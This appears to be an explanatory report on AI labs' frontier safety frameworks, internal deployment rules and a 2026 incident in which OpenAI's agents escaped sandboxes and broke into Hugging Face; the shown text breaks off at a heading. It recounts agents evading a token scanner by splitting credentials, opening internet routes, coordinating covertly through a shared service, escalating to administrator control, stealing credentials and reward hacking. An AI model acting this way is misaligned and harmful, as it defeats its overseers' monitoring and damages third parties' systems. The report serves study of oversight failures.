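# Whether an AI lab's internal safety guardrails can lose touch with its actual research

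## What are a lab's internal safety guardrails, and what would it mean for them to track its research?

An AI lab's internal safety guardrails are the rules, tests, protective measures and review bodies it uses to govern its most capable models. The labs have written most of these rules themselves, starting in 2023, and they also apply them. OpenAI, for example, defines what would make one of its models dangerous, tests for it, and decides how to respond to the result. This arrangement protects people only while the rules match what the lab's researchers and models are actually doing. That match came into doubt in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

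### The parts of the system

The central document is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a company sets out which abilities of a model it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, when METR compared the existing policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one. The policies differ a good deal. All twelve companies describe protections for the models they release, nine define danger thresholds, and eight name conditions under which they would stop developing a model altogether. Three frameworks are the best known:

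- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) first released in September 2023. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs levels of dangerous ability with planned protections and commits the company to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which began as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability needs them while it is still in development.
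- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, begun in May 2024. Google DeepMind works out the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets what it calls Critical Capability Levels at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one of them.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In hacking, OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking, the first model it had placed at that level.

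OpenAI uses two kinds of evaluation to assess a model's capabilities. Automated tests, which are easy to repeat for every model, produce a score, and the company decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. Slower investigations use human experts, outside evaluators or laboratory studies to check what the scores mean. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

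Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. Some protect against malicious users. For example, the company may train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict access. Others protect against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company may monitor the model's actions and block harmful ones, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems and the internet.

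Someone then has to read the results and act on them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of the company's directors.

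The public mostly sees the system card, a document that a company publishes when it launches a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also writes periodic assessments called Risk Reports. Each covers every model the company has released as of a certain date, along with any model used only internally that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has reported on before. In each report, Anthropic must also state whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why.

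The law now requires some of this. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this sort. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so the company still writes most of the commitments that the law requires it to keep.

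### What happens before a release

Labs use AI models internally long before launching them, so the danger can start earlier than readers who know these models only as products may expect.

To train a model, a cluster of computers first adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text. In a second phase, the lab shapes the model for particular work. Much of this phase consists of reinforcement learning runs, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic grader scores the result, and the training procedure makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that labs apply after the initial training. That matters for safety because a model learning to act as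 an agent repeatedly runs code and operates tools in the research environment, the computers and services where the lab trains and tests models, apart from those that serve customers.

During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, and testers examine some of them. If the model looks useful, staff start to work with it. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own people and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. Staff can use the model for much more than writing code. Anthropic's policy, for example, specifically covers models that the company deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Any release to customers comes after internal deployment.

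OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. OpenAI made both statements after the Hugging Face intrusion.

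### Tracking as a chain of six links

A lab's rules track its research when a change in what the models or researchers do leads to the right change in protection in time. This requires six conditions.

1. *The rule covers the activity.* OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks its existing safeguards analysis does not address. Work that falls outside the wording triggers no test and no report.

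2. *Someone observes the activity.* For the point at which models can automate research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state: complete logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems would search for worrying behaviour by people and models alike. The company lists this as something to achieve.

3. *A test measures it.* This has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost makes the general point that oversight presupposes an overseer who is able to evaluate the system. (His comparison of six oversight arrangements rests on his own ratings alone, and he offers the patterns in it as hypotheses.)

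4. *Someone judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.* Scores seldom settle this. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that the assessments behind such a finding were more subjective than it would like.

5. *The lab applies the required safeguard,* and keeps it running. Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practice in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures.

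6. *The lab revises the rule for the right reasons.* Rules about a fast-moving technology have to change, and Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years. New knowledge about a risk is a good reason to rewrite a rule; the discovery that the rule has become inconvenient is a bad one. Anthropic draws a similar line for its published safety goals, which it says it will try not to weaken simply because it failed to meet them. Timing counts too. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical ability. On August 18, 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at that level.

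Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chain can be unreliable even when each link is fairly reliable. If each of the six links held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 74% of the time. This figure only illustrates how failures compound, because real links are not independent. A hurried launch, for example, can spoil both the testing and the judging.

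Suppose a lab's framework requires a sealed network and live monitoring for any model that solves more than half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. In March, testers find that a checkpoint solves 31, so the review group approves ordinary safeguards, which the engineers install. After six more weeks of reinforcement learning, and with better tools, the model would solve 64. But the framework doesn't schedule another test until the week before release, so until then nobody at the lab knows that the model has passed the threshold.

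An auditor who opens the file will see a test on the scheduled date, an honestly reported score, a correct reading of the threshold and the prescribed safeguards in place. But a model that belongs on a sealed network under the lab's own rule is working on an open one. The lab stopped measuring in March, and every later decision relied on a weaker model's score. The file would also show no problem if the testers had set the right tasks but given the model poor instructions, so that it scored below its actual ability.

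### Two ways for rules and work to come apart

The classic account of this kind of gap in organisations is a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony". They argued that organisations have many formal departments, programmes and procedures that do little for the work itself because people outside expect them. A school or hospital that adopts the approved structures gains legitimacy, and with it money and protection from criticism, whether or not the structures help anyone to teach or heal. But the structures often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps them on display and lets daily work depart from them. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal rules from daily work decoupling. They added that a decoupled organisation tends to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap,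 and to rely on a general assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan's argument could fit an AI lab, where regulators, customers and employees all want to see a safety framework while research teams are judged by how capable their models are. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, and its policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The invented lab above would pass such a review. But Anthropic also says it is working towards outside review of the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which would check substance, and argues that public goals push it to do safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. If that is right, the formal structure shapes the daily work, which is the reverse of decoupling. A polished framework is therefore weak evidence either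 way, and a company's willingness to let people examine the underlying work is better evidence.

Practical drift can happen without an audience or any pretence. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, coined the term in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of a disaster over northern Iraq. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard, while an American radar plane was supervising the airspace. Snook found that over about three years each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own daily needs, and that no single blunder was big enough to explain the disaster. The general orders had the fighters sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but helicopter flights ahead of the sweep had become routine. The helicopter crews also used a different radio frequency and identification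 code from those the fighter pilots expected in the zone. Each adaptation made sense to the people who made it and did no harm on ordinary days. But each unit still assumed that the others followed the rules as written, and that morning the helicopter crews' safety depended on this false assumption.

Practical drift is the gradual departure of local practice from written procedure. In a lab, it might start when a researcher opens a network connection so that an experiment can fetch a software package, and a colleague copies the configuration for the next experiment. The safety team, which approved a sealed environment, still believes it has one. Decoupling leaves much the same gap between rules and practice, but an inspection should help tell the two apart, because drift surprises the people in charge, while under decoupling at least some people already know the rules are for show.

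### Broken rules, absent rules and false pictures

When something goes wrong at a lab, sometimes the lab has broken its rules, as critics tend to say. In other cases no rule applied, or people followed the rule but had wrong information.

In its account of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reports that it breached the policy's requirement to test every three months by finishing one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic also reports that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Both problems were minor, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But the second kind of problem can lead even a careful reviewer to a wrong decision, because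 a test that draws out too little of a model's ability can give a false score, while a test finished three days late still gives a true one.

Persuasion is an example of a risk that a lab's safety framework may not cover. In 2025 OpenAI removed the risk that a model might manipulate people's views from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and left it to other policies. OpenAI could therefore build a model with alarming powers of persuasion without breaching the framework.

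A breach calls for enforcement, a rule with a gap calls for redrafting, and a false picture calls for better tests and closer observation. Complaints procedures do little to correct a false picture. Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report suspected violations of their frameworks, but at the invented lab such a channel would have received no reports all spring, because nobody there had seen a violation.

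## Do the rules cover research inside the lab, or mainly the models it releases?

The main frameworks now cover both, but unevenly. The lab's duties before a release are fairly firm, but its duties while a model is still inside the lab depend on how dangerous the lab expects the model to be and how widely staff use it. A prototype that only a few researchers use and that is never released can fall outside most of the rules.

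### When a test comes due

Before training starts there is no model to test, so a rule can only be based on a forecast. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI extends the protections for Critical models in development to any model it expects to reach that level. During training, OpenAI will test a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest the model could cause severe harm before release. This threshold is high because OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework's testing also covers any agent that substantially advances the frontier of ability, "including significant agents deployed only internally", and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

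Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule, through its periodic Risk Reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review before internal deployment, and monitoring and sandboxing for models in training and under test. In November the company added an earlier condition. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had delayed that training by at least six weeks to meet them.

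Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. Until then it had reviewed safety cases before external launches. It now also reviews them before large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Tests a checkpoint if forecasts point to severe harm before release | Monitors and sandboxes models in training | Repeats early-warning tests |
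| Before staff use the model | Tests agents that substantially advance the frontier | Carries out a review before internal deployment | Reviews a safety case if use is large-scale and the model could automate AI research |
| Before release | Tests every frontier model and requires safeguards at High | Publishes a system card; the next Risk Report covers the model | Reviews a safety case if the model reaches a threshold |
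| Prototype that never ships | Applies the framework if the prototype is an agent well ahead of the frontier, or may reach Critical | Includes it in a Risk Report if it poses significantly greater risks than models already reported | Applies the internal review if large-scale use begins |

A test is only useful if a bad result leads to protection, and the required protections differ more between released and unreleased models than the tests do. If OpenAI finds that a model has High ability in biology, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. If only staff use the model, the framework requires just security controls, which protect the model from theft. High ability to speed up AI research also leads only to security controls. For High ability in hacking, however, OpenAI must have safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment".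 The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this attention to misalignment inside the company as a clear improvement on the first version. But it objected that only hacking triggered such safeguards, and that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked.

OpenAI had good reason to single out hacking. The framework warns that a model that can work alone for long periods and bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. OpenAI published that warning in April 2025, fifteen months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

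Anthropic's policy has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which the company expects to apply first to models that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Those models could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. For such models, Anthropic commits to report on their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It presents the policy's more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. These include dividing up internal access, reviewing code to limit the chances for sabotage and, for models that can automate research, controls strong enough to bind the company's chief executive. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard on sabotage but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following all the recommendations even if other companies do not.

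### Why release came first

When companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, they worried mostly about misuse, such as a stranger using a model to make a weapon or attack a computer network. That kind of harm needs a user with bad intentions, and a model has no outside users until the company releases it. Release was also a convenient time for a check because it has a date, the model is more or less finished, and the company can still hold it back. OpenAI's tests still reflect this history in their focus on what an attacker could get out of a model. For a long time, the models were also too weak to do severe harm in any setting. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

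An agent can do damage without a malicious user if it has tools and access to other systems, and a lab's own staff may give it more of both than any customer could. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to much of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more at this stage on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, particularly for attempts to bypass restrictions or send data to unauthorised places.

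Internal models also help to build later ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes over 80% of the company's code. A model in that position could hide an unwelcome result or add a subtle fault to an experiment, and researchers would struggle to tell this from ordinary error. Anthropic argues in its August Risk Report that, for several kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, a review timed to the release comes after the model has spent weeks or months in the setting where catastrophic harm is more likely.

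Companies in other industries also test unfinished products on their own staff, usually without endangering anyone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is more like a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

### The model that posted to GitHub

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a new model built to work alone for very long periods. This model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes how the model behaved in internal use.

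In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. But under the contest's rules, entrants submit their work on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and the model followed those rules instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the connection, but the model searched for about an hour, found a weakness and opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

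OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model that Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, soon built on it in one of them. The submission revealed a better schedule for adjusting a training setting, which is harmless, but a dangerous secret could have spread in the same way.

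OpenAI uses another episode to explain the weakness in its older controls, which judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. During a problem-solving task, the model noticed that other systems had made successful but private submissions, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them only when the program ran, so that the complete token never appeared in the text. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together they were an attempt to get other entrants' answers by bypassing a control that had just stopped the model.

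The model wrote openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole session would have found that explanation.

OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only staff use, so the scope of the rules doesn't fully explain the problem. The company's existing deployment evaluations also failed to capture this behaviour. Capability thresholds didn't address it because they concern what a model could do, not whether it follows instructions. The framework's clause on safeguards against misalignment would not obviously have helped either, because it concerns large-scale internal deployment and OpenAI describes this deployment as limited.

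OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new tests. After finding that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, it trained the new model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions in a session and can pause the session and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

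To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But the company gave no catch rate, and the model does not always try the same thing again in a replay. Some of the missed actions were also worrying. In one case the model tried, without a good reason, to connect to other OpenAI employees' computing environments. In another it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. These count as low severity partly because the attempts failed.

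When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the alert and decides whether to continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so a second reviewer would be a stronger check. Still, as of July 20, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. Transformer points out that no law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, and that the company disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

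This repair concerned internal deployment, and OpenAI still watched other research less closely. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking a hacking test without the safeguards of a released product.

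OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. These requirements depend on what a model can do and what it can access, so they suit agents better than a rule that depends on whether a release is planned.

### Legal duties for internal use

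California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model can fall under the law before anyone outside the company has used it. As Transformer reports, a large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. When it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", it must also review whether its protections are adequate. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

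These duties are light. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing requires a company's safety practices to meet a minimum standard. The quarterly assessments also stay private, because legislators dropped a requirement to publish them after companies objected. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use.

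OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, uses the law's thresholds for computing power, unlike its Preparedness Framework. The two may also define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, alleges this framework is weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of Anthropic by pointing to its support for SB 53, its extensive safety reports and its decision to delay the model Mythos.

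The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of the development process. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. They set "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, which may be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. A company could therefore set trigger points at the first internal use of an agent and at each new network connection. But the company chooses the points, and it doesn't have to complete the full risk assessment until just before the model goes on the market.

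The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before it allows broad internal use. This would be better than waiting for release, but "broad" makes the protection depend on how much a model is used, as do "large-scale" in OpenAI's framework and "extensively" in SB 53. Such a threshold suits risks that grow with the number of users, such as a model slowly corrupting a company's code, better than it suits the risk of escape. An escape needs only one session, and the model that posted to GitHub took about an hour while in limited use.

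However, OpenAI discovered the problem through limited use, and it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A full assessment before anyone uses the model would have to predict behaviour that appears only in real work. So a sensible rule would require containment and monitoring from the first session, then a fuller assessment based on the early sessions before wider use.

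*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation that would move the legal duty earlier. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and regulators could block either step.

### Why research can't have every safeguard

To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a lab has to let it try, so OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses. Other models lack safeguards because they are unfinished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have completed its safety and alignment training. Some safety research also needs badly behaved models. One argument in Anthropic's Risk Report rests on the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training processes.

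Full coverage would also slow research. When OpenAI tightened its research environments after the Hugging Face intrusion, it reported great cost and delays to frontier research, and a significant number of projects were still on hold in August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, because a blanket halt also stops the research that produces better safeguards.

These are good reasons to let researchers switch off a model's refusals, but not to relax other safeguards. A research model without refusals or filters may need stronger isolation and closer monitoring than a released product, because the research environment has to make up for the missing protections. The lab also needs to limit how staff use the model, since a version that helps with anything will also help a malicious employee. This is why Anthropic's industry recommendations include an internal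 usage policy and controls that privileged staff cannot easily bypass.

Sandboxes also need testing against models as capable as the ones they contain. In September, OpenAI issued guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment. The guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them and every service the model could reach, including a stored copy of the internet. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new offline environment, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded a sandbox alone cannot contain a highly capable model, and now keeps its frontier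 training environment off the live internet and behind several layers of isolation.

A lab needs to know how well a model can hack before it can choose a sandbox strong enough to hold it, but it finds out by running a hacking test inside a sandbox. An old score may not help, because it may describe a weaker model. It is safer to assume the highest ability the model might plausibly have, and to relax the controls only if tests show that it is less capable. OpenAI took the first of these steps with Astra. By August 18 it was requiring its strictest security controls for all work with the model because Astra might have Critical ability.

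## How did OpenAI's agents break its rules for weeks before they were stopped?

OpenAI's staff noticed part of what the agents were doing at least three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After the first sighting, in late May 2026, the activity continued. After the second, on-call staff let the test continue. After the third, engineers repaired the service the agents had taken over, and the tests restarted two days later. As far as the record shows, nobody connected these sightings until after the break-in.

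OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, 2026, gives the fullest account. OpenAI dates the first sighting to around May 26, so the day count in this table is approximate.

| Day | Date | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 26 | Agents reach the internet from a closed sandbox | One internal team |
| 32 | June 27 | An alert reveals agents scanning the research network | On-call responders |
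| 40 | July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over a shared service | Leaders of the incident response, who did not know about the message board |
| 42 | July 7 | Hacking tests resume | Staff who approved the restart |
| 46–48 | July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 54 | July 19 | A new alert leads responders to start stopping the tests | Security responders |
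| 55 | July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Responders and executives |

### A closed sandbox with one shared service

In many of its training and testing runs, OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a commercial package storage service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could go online to fetch packages the agents requested. Many runs also logged in to it with the same credential, so agents in separate sandboxes shared a place where they could leave files.

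OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The arrangement would suit programs that only install packages. But it depended on the agents using the service as intended, despite the warning in the framework that a capable model might bypass its sandbox.

The July break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with attacks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. So the agents had to stay offline, work alone and solve the task in the intended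 way, but they went on to break all three rules.

### The first sightings

The trouble began in training on May 8, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files the agent could not reach. After reasoning about the problem at length, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. On May 12, an agent in another run needed a missing protein database file. It worked out that agents elsewhere might see anything it left in Artifactory, so it left a note there asking for a copy. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the credential they needed to do this, so they did not have to break into anything.

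By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw that made Artifactory pass their requests to the open internet, partly using information from this improvised message board. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online. More exactly, one team knew, and it matters a lot whether anyone else did.

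The agents may also have gone further in May than OpenAI's report describes. OpenAI disclosed that on May 13 an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for a way in. He and the other researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that this led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event, had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged, and was committed to sharing what it learned.

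On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used a second flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. They created lasting accounts and, over the following days, installed scripts that let them run commands on the service. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert that something was scanning the research network for ways into other machines. The responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

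### The repair and the break-in

Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. When responders investigated the next day, they found the unauthorised account and the scripts, which showed that the agents had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the known route to administrator access and told the manufacturer about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. But the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed, or how significant it was that agents were communicating, and they repaired the security flaw without asking why agents in separate tests had been cooperating.

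The rebuilt service came online early on July 6 and at first blocked attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI let the hacking tests resume on July 7. An agent was on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave notes, by writing them in folder names.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential information when they processed it. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

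The attack ended without OpenAI knowingly stopping it. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised an alert about the agents earlier that day. Responders began to shut down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

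On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to an attack on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the chronology. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to warn it about stolen credentials, and learned that its own agents had probably stolen them. It said so publicly the next day.

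### What the agents learned in training

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release this model, and OpenAI's framework is least clear about the company's duties for such prototypes. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar in scale and which OpenAI also sells, played a small role.

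In reinforcement learning, an agent can earn rewards through a trick its designers did not foresee, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the testing tool to reach the original program, copied the answer and received the reward. In another task, a social media post had to carry a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the grader rewarded this too.

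OpenAI reviewed the reasoning text from training and found that these habits had grown. In one run that contributed to the research model, the agents went out of bounds to probe their infrastructure more and more often. In a run that OpenAI checked for unauthorised communication, the overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication began as a side effect of teaching its models to collaborate through an official tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the rewards for exploiting the environment the report's most uncomfortable finding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the agents did in July.

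The delay after May also mattered because an unrepaired security hole in a training environment not only leaves more time for misuse but can also teach the model that looking for holes is rewarded. OpenAI states that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet route were open. It has not measured how much of the model's behaviour came from those weeks, but a halt in May would have removed at least that influence.

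Impossible tasks gave the agents a motive to break the rules. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, though any given unsolved task may only be very hard.

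OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. It found that the longer agents reasoned, the more likely they were to find and join the board. An agent that gave up on a hopeless task would have done less harm, but OpenAI had trained the model to keep going.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. The scale was certainly exceptional, but the conditions behind it seem much less rare. A blocked task had already led an agent to attack Artifactory on May 8, persistence was a training goal, and the shared credential was part of the design. Some version of the message board was therefore likely to appear eventually.

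### What the outside investigators found

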